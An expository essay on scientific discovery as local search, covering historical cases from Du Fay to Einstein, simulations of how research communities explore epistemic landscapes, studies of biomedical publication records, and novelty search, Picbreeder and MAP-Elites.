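Du Fay's and Ampère's experiments resembled local search in several ways. Both men usually changed one condition at a time, compared the result with the previous one, and kept what worked as the base for the next trial. Du Fay knew how to float a gold leaf before he brought copal near it, and Ampère used his needle to detect currents in later experiments. Neither surveyed all the possible rules and chose the best.

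Changing one thing at a time can give confusing results when the effect of each change depends on the rest of the set-up, as with epistasis in evolution. Replacing glass with copal turns repulsion into attraction if the other body is glass, but attraction into repulsion if the other body is copal. Du Fay's early results therefore looked chaotic until he fixed the electricity of the leaf and changed only the third body.

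The main objection to calling this local search is that a new concept changes the space being searched. A hill climber can compare two genotypes because both are points in the same space. Before Du Fay, nobody could have written down the description "these two bodies have different kinds of electricity", so it was not yet a point in the space, even a low-scoring one. Steinle argues that experimenters need stable concepts before they can state a precise hypothesis.

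One reply is that forming a concept can itself be a small step. This is informative only if we say beforehand which changes count as small, because otherwise every discovery is local by definition. One reasonable standard is whether most of the earlier results and methods survive. Du Fay kept the glass tube, the test for attraction and the earlier rule about transfer, and split one category into two. Ampère's change was larger, since he had to treat the battery and the wire as one circuit and give it a direction. Both changes were local by this standard, although neither was a search of a fixed space.

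### Where new ideas come from

The Victorian philosopher William Whewell thought that every discovery began with a "happy thought" that no method could produce, but that still needed preparation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* quotes his comparison of a lucky observation with "the spark which discharges a gun already loaded and pointed". Many philosophers in the early twentieth century agreed that no method could produce new ideas. They left the origin of ideas to psychologists and studied only how scientists justify them.

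In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all real gains in knowledge come from an evolutionary process of blind variation and selective retention. This process requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them and a way to keep those selected. A variation is blind in Campbell's sense if whoever produces it does not already know whether it will work, so it need not be random.

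One objection is that scientists' guesses are directed. After the copal result, for example, Du Fay compared more materials because material was the likely cause. Campbell replied that the knowledge guiding such guesses came from earlier blind trials by people or their ancestors. He compared it to eyesight, which lets an animal find a way through obstacles without bumping into them, but which evolved by trial and error. He thought guesses that go beyond existing knowledge are still blind.

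This reply may be right about where knowledge ultimately comes from, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any successful guess can count as the result of earlier trials. It also explains little about speed, which depends heavily on how good the guidance is. Herbert Simon, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, illustrated this with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries whole combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the thief can solve the dials one by one in about 500 attempts.

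Simon and his colleague Allen Newell described problem solving as heuristic search. The solver starts from the current state and uses rules of thumb to choose which of a limited number of operations to try. From the late 1970s, Simon, Pat Langley and others built programs called BACON that rediscovered scientific laws in this way. If two quantities rise together, the program tries their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it tries their product. If a result is constant, it reports a law. The table shows how these rules lead to Kepler's third law, where D is a planet's average distance from the Sun and P is the time it takes to orbit the Sun, both relative to the Earth's.

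| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program tries D/P. This falls as D rises, so the program multiplies D/P by D to get D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these two terms and finds that the result, D³/P², is constant. In three steps, the program reaches a law that took Kepler many years to find. But the programmers had already chosen distance and time as the quantities to compare. Later versions could add hidden properties such as specific heat, but people still chose the starting variables. Most of Du Fay's and Ampère's work was finding the right variables.

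Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023) make a stronger claim in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*. They argue that when people develop an overall model of the world, innovation is "necessarily incremental". There are infinitely many possible models, so nobody can look for the best one directly. People instead make random small changes to their current model, recombine parts of it, and keep what works better. Du Fay's rules fit this pattern fairly well:

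1. An electric body attracts other bodies.
2. An electric body attracts other bodies, but repels those it has electrified.
3. An electric body attracts other bodies, but repels those with the same kind of electricity.

Each rule is an edit of the one before. The third needs a new term, but the sentence changes only slightly. However, recombining large parts can produce large changes, so "incremental" describes how people build new ideas and does not guarantee that each result resembles the last.

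The historian Thomas Kuhn drew a sharper contrast between small and large changes in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a shared framework that he called a paradigm. When enough results don't fit, the field may enter a crisis and replace the framework in a revolution. This resembles a hill climb followed by a jump. But Du Fay's work was neither normal science nor a revolution, because Kuhn used electricity before Franklin as an example of a field without a shared paradigm. Kuhn also doubted that science approaches a fixed goal, and if there is no such goal, science has no global optimum to find. He thought science moves away from earlier states without moving towards a final one, as Darwinian evolution does.

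### Did Einstein leap?

General relativity is perhaps the strongest counterexample to local search, as the discovery that seems most like a leap to a distant peak. Albert Einstein replaced Newton's force of gravity with the curvature of space and time, though almost no experimental result required the change.

Einstein's notebooks and papers show eight years of intermediate steps. In 1907, while trying to fit gravity into his earlier theory of relativity, he realised that a falling person does not feel their own weight. By 1912 he had concluded that gravity must involve curved geometry, and he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help with the mathematics he needed, which Bernhard Riemann and later mathematicians had already developed for other reasons.

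Einstein's Zurich notebook from the winter of 1912–13 contains equations very close to the final ones. He rejected them, partly because he wrongly thought they did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. He and Grossmann published a different theory in 1913. Einstein and another friend, Michele Besso, used it to calculate the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds per century unexplained, and the new theory accounted for only 18.

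In November 1915 Einstein gave up the 1913 theory but kept much of its mathematics. One crucial change was to redefine the gravitational field, and he called the old definition a "fateful prejudice". He reused the method he had developed with Besso and this time got 43 arcseconds. A week later he presented the final equations. The historians Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn compare the 1913 theory to scaffolding that holds up an arch during construction.

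General relativity is a good counterexample to strict hill climbing, but it does not show that science needs leaps that skip the intermediate steps. Einstein moved away from nearly correct equations and came back to them almost three years later. He had few measurements he could use to check whether he was getting closer, and judged his attempts mainly by whether they conserved energy, agreed with Newton where Newton was right, and treated different observers alike. His notebooks cannot show how he got the idea of 1907, because they record only what he wrote down.

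### Is science stuck on a local peak?

Scientists who search locally might get stuck. In 1935 the Polish biologist Ludwik Fleck noticed how this could start. As a field matures, he wrote, its experiments become better defined but also less independent, because a system of earlier experiments and decisions carries them along (quoted in Steinle 2002, *Challenging Established Concepts*).

Mabrok (2026) generalises this worry in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*. In Mabrok's model, each possible scientific framework has a penalty score, which is higher if the framework leaves more unexplained, makes calculation harder or hides how nature works. Scientists make whichever small changes lower the score fastest. Mabrok claims that current science has reached a point where small changes bring little improvement, although a different framework would have a lower score.

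The paper describes four causes of lock-in:

- People find some kinds of explanation more natural, such as simple causes and things they can picture.
- Notation and mathematical tools make some questions easier to ask than others.
- Training, peer review and funding favour work that builds on accepted methods.
- Wars and rivalries between states decide which fields get money and whose methods spread.

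One of Mabrok's main examples is the theory of how wings produce lift. The equations for an ideal fluid allow infinitely many flows round a wing. In the early twentieth century, Martin Kutta picked out the right one by requiring the air to leave the sharp rear edge smoothly. This works well for ordinary wings, but not for shapes with several sharp edges or none. In 2022 Haithem Taha and Cody Gonzalez proposed choosing the flow with a principle that Heinrich Hertz published in the nineteenth century, which makes Kutta's condition a special case. Mabrok notes that the pioneers of flight could have used Hertz's principle, but took a different approach.

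This is a plausible case of a neglected alternative, but it is weaker evidence of a trap. Engineers could already use computers to calculate the flow around unusual shapes, so the old framework had not stopped them from making progress. Taha also reached the alternative from within ordinary science, by studying the history of mechanics, so the barrier could be crossed, though it may have been hard to cross.

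Zhu, Sun and Du (2026), in *How to Break Through the Ceiling of Scientific Progress*, use Wright's landscape to argue that science is "stranded on a local peak". They say funders and journals select too strictly, leaving too little room for the scientific equivalents of drift and recombination, such as unpopular projects and work across disciplines. As evidence, they note that research spending has grown while disruptive discoveries have become rarer, though they accept that other causes may contribute. Progress also slows in searches that are not stuck, as the theory of adaptive walks shows. The biological comparison gives little reason to expect much from drift, since even very small populations on the *E. coli* binding-site maps usually failed to reach a high peak.

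The biggest difficulty is that nobody can compare today's science with the science that would exist if physicists had made different choices in 1800. Biologists could show that the genetic code is not optimal because a computer can generate other codes and score them. Critics of science can show directly that a better framework exists only by finding one, and by then science has found a way to it. It is also unclear how to score a framework, because one that is easier to calculate with may explain less, and Mabrok gives no rule for weighing ease of calculation against explanation.

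Historians can sometimes compare paths that different people did take. Michael Faraday began to study electromagnetism seriously in 1821, a year after Ampère. He started from the same discovery and knew some of Ampère's work, but developed concepts incompatible with Ampère's, based on lines of force that fill the space around wires and magnets. Most physicists who knew of these ideas could hardly understand them, and began to take them seriously only in the late 1850s, when Maxwell started to express them mathematically. Maxwell's field theory eventually replaced the forces at a distance that Ampère had favoured. Physicists had neglected a better framework for decades, which supports Mabrok, but they could adopt it because Faraday had kept working on it.

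## How groups of scientists search: simulations and publication records

A scientific community can explore several approaches at once, as physicists did when Ampère and Faraday developed rival ideas, so one member can get stuck without holding up the rest. How well this works depends on how scientists choose what to study and how readily they copy each other. Philosophers have simulated these choices on invented landscapes, and sociologists have looked for evidence of them in millions of biomedical papers. In many of the simulations, groups do best when their members don't all move to the best approach they know of. The sociologists found that most published biomedical work stays close to what is already known, but they can't tell from the papers how much science loses as a result.

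### Two hills and three kinds of scientist

In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) adapted Wright's fitness landscape to research. Each point on an epistemic landscape is a research approach, which combines a question, instruments, a way of analysing the data and some background theory. The point's height is the scientific significance of what the approach would reveal. Each landscape covers a single, fairly narrow topic, such as how young children engage in pretend play.

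Their landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 squares, which represent 10,201 approaches. The edges wrap round, so a scientist who walks off one side reappears on the other. Two smooth hills cover about a fifth of the grid, and everywhere else the significance is zero. The scientists start at random places on the flat ground and cannot see the whole map. Visiting a square uses no resources and always reveals its true significance.

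Weisberg and Muldoon wrote rules for three kinds of scientist:

- Lone searchers ignore everyone else. They walk in a straight line and keep going while significance rises. When it falls, they step back and set off in a new random direction. On flat ground they occasionally change direction.
- Followers look at the eight squares around them and move to one that somebody has already visited, if it is better than their own. Otherwise they move to an unvisited square, and if there isn't one they stop.
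- Mavericks move to a random neighbouring square that nobody has visited. If their last step took them downhill, they step back and choose a new direction. If every neighbouring square has had a visitor, they move to a higher one or stop.

Mavericks seemed to do far better than followers or lone searchers. Groups of ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, taking 80 rounds on average. Ten lone searchers found both in 95% of runs, but took a median of 2,553 rounds. No group of ten followers found both, and only 12% of groups of 200 did. Weisberg and Muldoon also measured progress, the share of significant squares that anyone had visited. A group of 400 mavericks reached 90% within 200 rounds, while 400 followers reached only 17% in 1,000.

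Adding ten mavericks to 100 followers raised progress by 8 points, from 7% to 15%, while adding ten to 400 followers raised it by 11 points, from 17% to 28%. The gain should not have been larger in the larger group if it came only from the mavericks' own discoveries. Weisberg and Muldoon therefore concluded that mavericks also led followers to better areas. They thought mavericks probably cost more than followers, because mavericks can't borrow as many techniques or as much equipment from colleagues. The best community would then have many followers and a few mavericks.

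### Two programming errors

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson were suspicious of how slow the lone searchers were. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015), they simulated scientists who always walked in a straight line and ignored significance. Groups of ten found both peaks in a median of 1,430 rounds, much faster than the lone searchers, even though the lone searchers were designed to climb hills.

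The original code contained two errors. Lone searchers on flat ground stood still 98% of the time when they should have kept walking. Followers moved to visited squares that were at least as good as their own, when the rule required better ones. A follower on flat ground would take one step and then move back and forth between its new and previous squares for ever, because the two were equally good.

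Alexander and colleagues corrected the rules and ran the simulations again. The table shows their results for groups of 100.

| Rule | Median rounds to find both peaks | Significant squares visited after 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lone searchers | 41 | 74% |
| Followers | 52 | 23% |
| Mavericks | 54 | 37% |
| Swarm | 37 | 99% |

The swarm rule is adapted from models of flocking animals. Its members turn away from anyone who comes too close, and when they are on a hill they have a small chance of guessing the way to the top. They also never stop walking, while agents following the other rules stay at a peak once they find it, so the last column makes the swarm look better than it is.

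Mavericks still covered more ground than followers, so avoiding repetition did help, but lone searchers, who learned nothing from anyone, covered more than either. Mavericks also no longer helped followers explore. They had appeared to do so only because the programming error had trapped the followers. When Alexander and colleagues counted each type's discoveries separately, 100 followers visited 23% of the significant squares without mavericks and 21% when they shared the landscape with 50 mavericks.

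### When a mixed group does best

A different division of labour does help. Thoma (2013), in *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*, pointed out that followers spend much of their time on squares others have already visited. This adds nothing in a model where only the first visit counts, and few real scientists would want to work that way. Thoma's scientists all avoid repetition, but they differ in how close they like to stay to others' work. "Explorers" move to the unvisited square farthest from other people's squares, and climb hills when nobody else is near. "Extractors" move to the unvisited square closest to the best discovery someone else has made nearby.

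Thoma simulated groups of 40 scientists on a similar landscape with two hills and varied how far each scientist could see and move in one round. The table shows which mix of scientists had found the largest share of the total significance after 150 rounds.

| Range of sight and movement | Best mix | Significance found |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent squares | 100% explorers | 67.4% |
| 3 squares | 30% explorers | 82.9% |
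| 10 squares | 30% explorers | 93.5% |
| The whole landscape | 70% explorers | 62.5% |

If scientists can move only to adjacent squares, the explorers' trails block the extractors, many of whom never reach a hill. With a longer range, extractors can jump over the trails, so explorers find the hills and extractors work through them. At a range of ten squares, explorers alone had found 58% after 150 rounds and extractors alone 85%, both less than the best mix.

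Every group did worse with an unlimited range, because all the extractors gathered around the best discovery so far, then left that hill as soon as someone found a higher one. Scientists who knew less about distant work stayed where they were and finished the work nearby.

Whether dividing the labour helps therefore depends on how large one step is. Thoma argues that the middle range is the most realistic. If a round represents a month of work, scientists limited to adjacent squares would know nothing about research they could be doing themselves two months later. The fences may also exist only because the grid has only two dimensions. A landscape with more dimensions has more ways round them, as Gavrilets argued about valleys in evolution.

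In Thoma's model, the interests of individual scientists also conflict with those of the group. At a range of ten squares, explorers found less significance per move than extractors in every mix of the two, so a scientist who wanted important results would choose to be an extractor. If all scientists did this, the group would lose the explorers it needs. Thoma suggests that the extra prestige and grants scientists get for novel work may offset this incentive.

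### Copying on rugged landscapes

Two smooth hills are an easy test, so Alexander and colleagues also tried Kauffman's NK landscapes, with each site standing for a statement that a scientist either believes or doesn't. The simulated scientists changed one belief at a time and kept the changes that helped. In one version, whenever a change helped one scientist, all the others made it too.

This sharing made almost no difference on landscapes built from random numbers. With 96 beliefs and K = 4, the average score after 1,000 rounds was 0.72 with sharing and 0.70 without. The reason is epistasis. A change that helps one scientist may harm another whose other beliefs are different. Sharing helped on a more regular landscape, where each belief scored better the more it agreed with its neighbours. It cut the average search there from nearly 1,000 steps to 278. Nobody knows which kind of landscape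 a real research topic has, so Alexander and colleagues doubt that models like these can show that any one way of organising research is best.

Scientists can avoid the problem of epistasis by copying a colleague's whole approach, which works as well for them as it did for the colleague. David Lazer and Allan Friedman modelled this in 2007. Each member of a group could see the solutions of their contacts in a communication network. If the best of these was better than their own, they copied all of it. Otherwise, they changed one site and kept the change if it helped.

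Groups with many connections improved faster at first, but groups with few connections ended with better solutions. In a well-connected group, everyone soon hears about the best early solution and adopts it, so nobody develops the others. Sparse connections slow this down, as the partial separation of populations does in Wright's theory.

Copying allows very long jumps. With 20 sites, two random solutions differ at ten on average, so the first copy typically changes about ten sites at once. But a copier can only adopt a solution that someone in the group already has. Every new solution comes from a single small change, so the group can reach only peaks that lie uphill from a solution someone still holds.

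### Better can beat best

If agreeing too fast is the danger, scientists could keep all their contacts but copy the best one less readily. In *Better than Best*, the philosopher Jingyi Wu (2023) compared two simulated groups of 100 on NK landscapes with 20 sites, which have just over a million solutions. Members of one group copied the best solution among their contacts, while members of the other copied a randomly chosen contact whose solution was better than their own. Both groups started with the same solutions and network.

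The group that copied the best led at first, but the other group usually finished higher. This happened in more than 74% of the combinations of settings that Wu tried, including every one in which members copied less than once a round. The gap grew as the network became denser, because the group that copied the best lost much more from extra connections.

For example, suppose a group knows three approaches, with invented scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Small changes could raise the second to 0.9, but the third only to 0.7. If everyone copies the best approach, they all move to the third and end at 0.7. If each person instead copies a randomly chosen better approach, those with the second still move to the third, but some of those with the first move to the second. They then have until the next round of copying to improve it. If they overtake the third approach by then, others will start to join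 them and the group can reach 0.9.

This also shows why the timing of copying matters. If people copy every round, those who have just adopted the second approach will leave it before they can improve it. Wu describes another danger, in which people on a less promising approach reach its peak first and attract everyone else before the more promising approach has developed. With longer gaps between rounds of copying, the group is more likely to find both peaks before it has to choose. Everyone ends up with the same solution, but the diversity has to last long enough for people to explore around each starting point.

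Everyone in Wu's successful group follows the same rule, so a group can work on diverse approaches even if all its scientists are of the same type. When Wu mixed the two types, those who copied the best did better than the others early on and equally well in the end. As with Thoma's explorers, the behaviour that helps the group puts the individual at some disadvantage.

Experiments with people have given mixed results. In Brackbill and Centola's *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020), groups of data scientists worked on complex statistical models in 16 competitions and shared their solutions through different networks. Groups whose networks spread information less efficiently consistently found better solutions. But in 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had reported that efficient networks did better in 256 online experiments, in which groups of 16 people searched a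 landscape with hidden peaks. They found this even though they had designed the landscape to favour inefficient networks. Their explanation was that players changed when they explored and when they copied depending on the network. Simulated scientists can't adjust like this because they follow a fixed rule.

### What biomedical scientists choose to study

Publication records show how real scientists choose what to study, on a much larger scale. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) analysed 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a biomedical index whose staff label each paper with the chemicals it discusses. They built a network of these chemicals, linking any two that appeared in the same paper. By 2008 the network had about 181,000 chemicals and 85 million links.

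They then classified every link in papers from 1983 to 2008. A "jump" involves a chemical that is new to the network. A "new" link joins two known chemicals that no earlier paper had linked. A "repeat" joins two that already had a link. An algorithm also grouped chemicals that often appear together into clusters, which roughly correspond to research fields. New and repeat links could lie within a cluster or connect two clusters. For example, a 2007 paper reported that a small protein fragment protects nerve cells from a toxin called kainic acid. No earlier paper had linked the fragment to the toxin, and both belonged to a cluster related to neurobiology, so this was a new link within a cluster.

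| Type | Share of links, 1983–2008 | Average citations of papers, 1983–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 85.8% | 8.38 |
| New | 12.4% | 11.00 |
| Jump | 1.8% | 12.90 |

The last column shows citations in the three years after publication. Each paper's category depends on its most novel link, so a paper with one new chemical counts as a jump even if all its other links are repeats.

These shares hardly changed in 25 years, although the number of possible but unexplored links for every known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Foster and colleagues infer that scientists have increasingly favoured established knowledge over new possibilities. That conclusion depends on how many of the unexplored links are worth exploring. Most pairs of chemicals are probably not related in any interesting way, and if the share of promising pairs fell as the network grew, scientists may not have become any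 more cautious.

The 85.8% figure also makes research look more repetitive than it is. It counts links, and a paper that mentions ten chemicals contributes 45 of them, one for each pair, some of which may be incidental. A new discovery can also produce a repeat link. If a paper discovers how insulin lowers glucose in a particular tissue, its link between the two would count as a repeat, because thousands of earlier papers mention both.

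Other studies also suggest that scientists search locally. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, examined three decades of discoveries about how yeast genes and proteins interact, and found that researchers preferred familiar subjects to new ones. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* finds that scientists combine only a small percentage of the published facts about compounds, genes and diseases into new discoveries, and that they combine two facts faster when the original papers are close together in the citation network.

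### Does novelty pay?

On average, papers with new links or new chemicals receive more citations, but a scientist choosing a project doesn't know whether it will lead to a paper. Foster and colleagues therefore calculated how often novel projects would have to succeed to be worth the risk. A project's expected number of citations is its chance of publication multiplied by the average for that type of paper. Repeat papers average 8.38 citations and new ones 11.00, so a new project does at least as well as a repeat project if its chance of publication is at least 76% (8.38/11.00) of the repeat project's chance. For a jump, the figure is 65%. If 80% of repeat projects led to a paper, for example, 61% of new projects and 52% of jumps would have to do so.

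Foster and colleagues think that novel projects fail more often than this, and that scientists who want citations should therefore choose safe ones. This is plausible, but they could not check it, because MEDLINE contains only published work. The calculation also ignores time, and the case for a novel project is weaker still if it takes twice as long as a safe one.

Novel work is also risky once published, because its citations vary more. The rarer a type of link is, the higher the average number of citations and the wider the spread. Rarity explains 29% of the variation among 100 citation averages, one for each of five types of link in each of 20 years. It doesn't necessarily explain as much of the variation between individual papers.

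Scientists may accept the risk because they hope for a very large success. Foster and colleagues found that papers by winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry introduced new chemicals and new links more often than typical papers did. Winners of the most prestigious prizes were especially likely to add new links within a cluster. So the work that wins the highest recognition is often new but close to what the field already knows. The data can't show that novelty won the prizes, and Foster and colleagues ask whether the winners take more risks, see further ahead or are just luckier.

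Careers and funding probably explain some of the caution. Jon Lorsch, who directed the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, says in Nautilus' *Why is biomedical research so conservative* that most scientists don't want to be conservative, but that tight funding forces them and their grant reviewers to be. Foster and colleagues suggest giving scientists job security early in their careers and funding people instead of projects.

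### Would bolder choices speed up discovery?

A second study, by some of the same researchers, tried to measure how much caution reduces the efficiency of research. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues modelled science as a series of experiments that gradually uncover a network of links between molecules. They used millions of biomedical papers published over 30 years and, according to Inside Science, 30,000 patents. They measured efficiency by the number of experiments needed to find a given share of the links now known, as Ball explains in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*.

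Rzhetsky and colleagues tested thousands of research strategies on a supercomputer, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). The efficient strategies became riskier as a field matured, and linked molecules that were farther apart. Real scientists instead concentrated increasingly on well-studied, central molecules. This works in a young field, where many experiments near the centre reveal something new, but leads to a lot of duplicated work in an older one. The team also found that discovery would be faster if scientists repeated less work, and publishing failed experiments would help with that.

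The advice to take more risks later is the opposite of simulated annealing, where the risks come early, because the goals differ. Annealing is meant to find one very good solution and has to settle near it. Rzhetsky and colleagues' strategies are meant to uncover as many links as possible, and each link counts only once, so the supply of new links near the centre runs out. Scientists want both important discoveries and broad knowledge, so neither schedule is right for all research.

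The comparison also gives every link the same value, although one link may lead to a new drug and another to nothing. It measures how fast a strategy would rediscover what scientists have already found. The known network contains many links near the central molecules because scientists looked there. A bold strategy might find many links elsewhere, or few, but this measure would not count them. The study therefore gives good evidence that biomedical scientists duplicate a lot of work, but weaker evidence about how much faster science could go.

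### What nobody has measured

The simulations need a height for every approach, including those nobody has tried, and the publication records don't provide this. Biologists could map an enzyme's variants and then see where climbs end. Doing the same for a research topic would require many teams to attack the same problem by every possible approach, including the ones that look hopeless. Without such a map, nobody can say whether biomedicine is more like Thoma's two hills, where a mixed group does well, or like an NK landscape.

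The simulated scientists also never make mistakes. If they did, repeating other people's work would be useful. Alexander and colleagues point out that mavericks might miss a peak for a very long time if its first visitor misjudged it, because they avoid places where someone has already been. Some of the 85.8% of repeat links are presumably checks of this kind. But checks are less useful when the people doing them share methods and assumptions. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* compares tens of thousands of published claims about how drugs affect genes with data from large-scale experiments. Claims from decentralised communities, whose members used more varied methods, were more likely to agree with the experimental data. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that separate groups catch each other's errors as well as keeping neglected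 approaches alive.

Cit counts are a poor measure of height on the landscape. The philosopher Remco Heesen explains that a simple model can closely match the distribution of citations across papers by assuming that new papers cite old ones in proportion to the citations they already have, regardless of what the papers say. Heesen prefers a model in which content does matter, but the match shows that a few papers could collect most of the citations without being much better than the rest. Papers that introduce a chemical may also gain citations just because later authors need something to cite when they mention it.

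A three-year count especially undervalues work that other scientists are slow to understand. Faraday's lines of force, which most physicists accepted only decades after he published them, would probably have scored close to zero on Foster and colleagues' measure.

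## Searching for novelty instead of a goal

Local search and global optimisation both rely on a score. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley think that scoring by closeness to the goal often hinders the search in hard problems, because the steps that lead to the goal may not resemble it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), they tested a search that ignores the goal and rewards only novel behaviour. It solved some problems that a goal-directed search nearly always failed to solve, but only when the range of possible behaviours was fairly limited and someone had decided in advance which differences counted.

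### Why a goal can mislead

A finger trap is a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push them together, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a search that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. They accept that simulated annealing and similar methods help with some deceptive problems. But those methods are still guided by the score, and may fail if the score is misleading almost everywhere.

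*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the problem gets worse as goals become more ambitious. People can usually tell which intermediate results are useful for reaching a nearby goal, but they don't know what the stepping stones to a distant one look like, so they can't reward them. Lenski's bacteria are a possible example from nature, since selection for growth on glucose delayed the much larger gain from eating citrate.

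### How novelty search works

Novelty search needs a behaviour description, which is a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, it could be the place where the robot stopped. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Test each candidate and record its behaviour.
2. Measure how far this behaviour is from those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates.
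3. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. Let the most novel candidates reproduce, with small random changes.

The novelty of candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the second nearest, and so on. If k is 3 and the distances are 2, 3 and 4, the novelty is their average, 3. A robot at distances of 10, 12 and 14 scores 12 and is more likely to reproduce, even if it stopped further from the exit. The archive makes the search less likely to return to places it has already visited.

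Novelty search still moves locally, because each new candidate is a slightly changed copy of an old one. Unlike hill climbing, it rewards candidates for differing from earlier ones rather than for getting closer to a goal.

Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for novelty need not wander for ever, because many candidates behave in the same way, so there are far fewer behaviours than candidates. They also used an algorithm called NEAT, which starts with very small neural networks and gradually adds to them, so simple behaviours tend to come first. For example, a two-legged robot can fall over in only so many ways, and once the search has found them, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

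### The maze experiment

Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the exit. Both mazes had dead ends close to the exit, and in the harder one the robot had to move well away from the exit before reaching it.

The experiment compared three ways of choosing which networks reproduced. Goal-directed search chose those whose robots stopped closest to the exit. Novelty search chose those whose robots stopped far from where others had stopped. The third method chose at random. Everything else was the same, and each run could test up to 250,000 networks.

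| Selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and goal-directed search about 56,000. In the hard maze, goal-directed search worked no better than choosing at random. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) later reported a similar result with other mazes. In the most deceptive of these, novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and goal-directed search in none.

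### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by calculating the brightness of every point from its position. The site showed a user 15 pictures. The user chose one or more as parents, and the NEAT algorithm produced 15 new ones by changing or combining their networks. Users could publish results they liked, and anyone else could continue breeding from them.

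*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports that the Picbreeder site opened in 2007 and held over 7,500 published pictures three years later. The average picture took about 151 generations to evolve, far more than one person would usually have the patience for. Most of the top-rated pictures did not have top-rated parents, so a site that kept only its top-rated pictures would have lost many of the pictures that led to them.

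One of the best-known pictures is a skull, which appeared after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users chose them because they liked them, not because they were trying to breed a skull.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, gave NEAT the skull and five other Picbreeder pictures as targets. The program now selected the pictures that most resembled the target. It ran 20 times for each target, with 150 pictures per generation instead of 15 and up to 30,000 generations per run.

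| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reproduced it | Average generations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – |

Woolley and Stanley think that a better measure of resemblance would not have helped. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a search guided by an accurate measure would be even more likely to discard them.

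The comparison is uneven, however, because Picbreeder's users did not have to find a skull and would have published something else if they had missed it. Woolley and Stanley accept that even a person could hardly breed the skull again from scratch, but reply that Picbreeder's real achievement is to keep producing interesting pictures, whichever they are. This is fair, but it supports the weaker claim that finding something good is easier than finding one particular thing. The maps of antibiotic resistance also showed this, but it doesn't help someone looking for a particular picture.

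The users also had some aims. "Face" and "Eye" were among their most common labels, so they probably recognised and kept anything that began to look like a face or an eye.

Later work showed that a search aimed at the skull can reach it. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) reproduced the skull almost perfectly using gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust every connection in a network to reduce the error. The method worked on a layered version of the network that had evolved on Picbreeder, but failed on the original layout.

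The two skulls look the same, but the networks that draw them are very different. Changing a single connection in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes in the trained network just distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that this disorder makes a network harder to build on, and that large AI models may have it too. Training towards a target reproduced the skull, but it may have left a worse starting point for the next discovery.

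### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality diversity methods reward both variety and performance. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. To design a fast robot, for example, an engineer might choose height and weight as the features of interest and divide each into ten ranges, which gives a table of 100 cells. The algorithm first fills some cells with random designs and then repeats these steps:

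1. Pick a random occupied cell and make a slightly changed copy of its robot.
2. Measure the copy's height, weight and speed.
3. Put the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or if the copy is faster than the robot already there.

Each cell improves by local search, but a changed design can also land in another cell. Suppose a change to a tall robot makes it shorter and slower. A hill climber would throw the new design away. MAP-Elites keeps it if it is the fastest short robot so far, and its descendants may become faster than any tall robot. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching.

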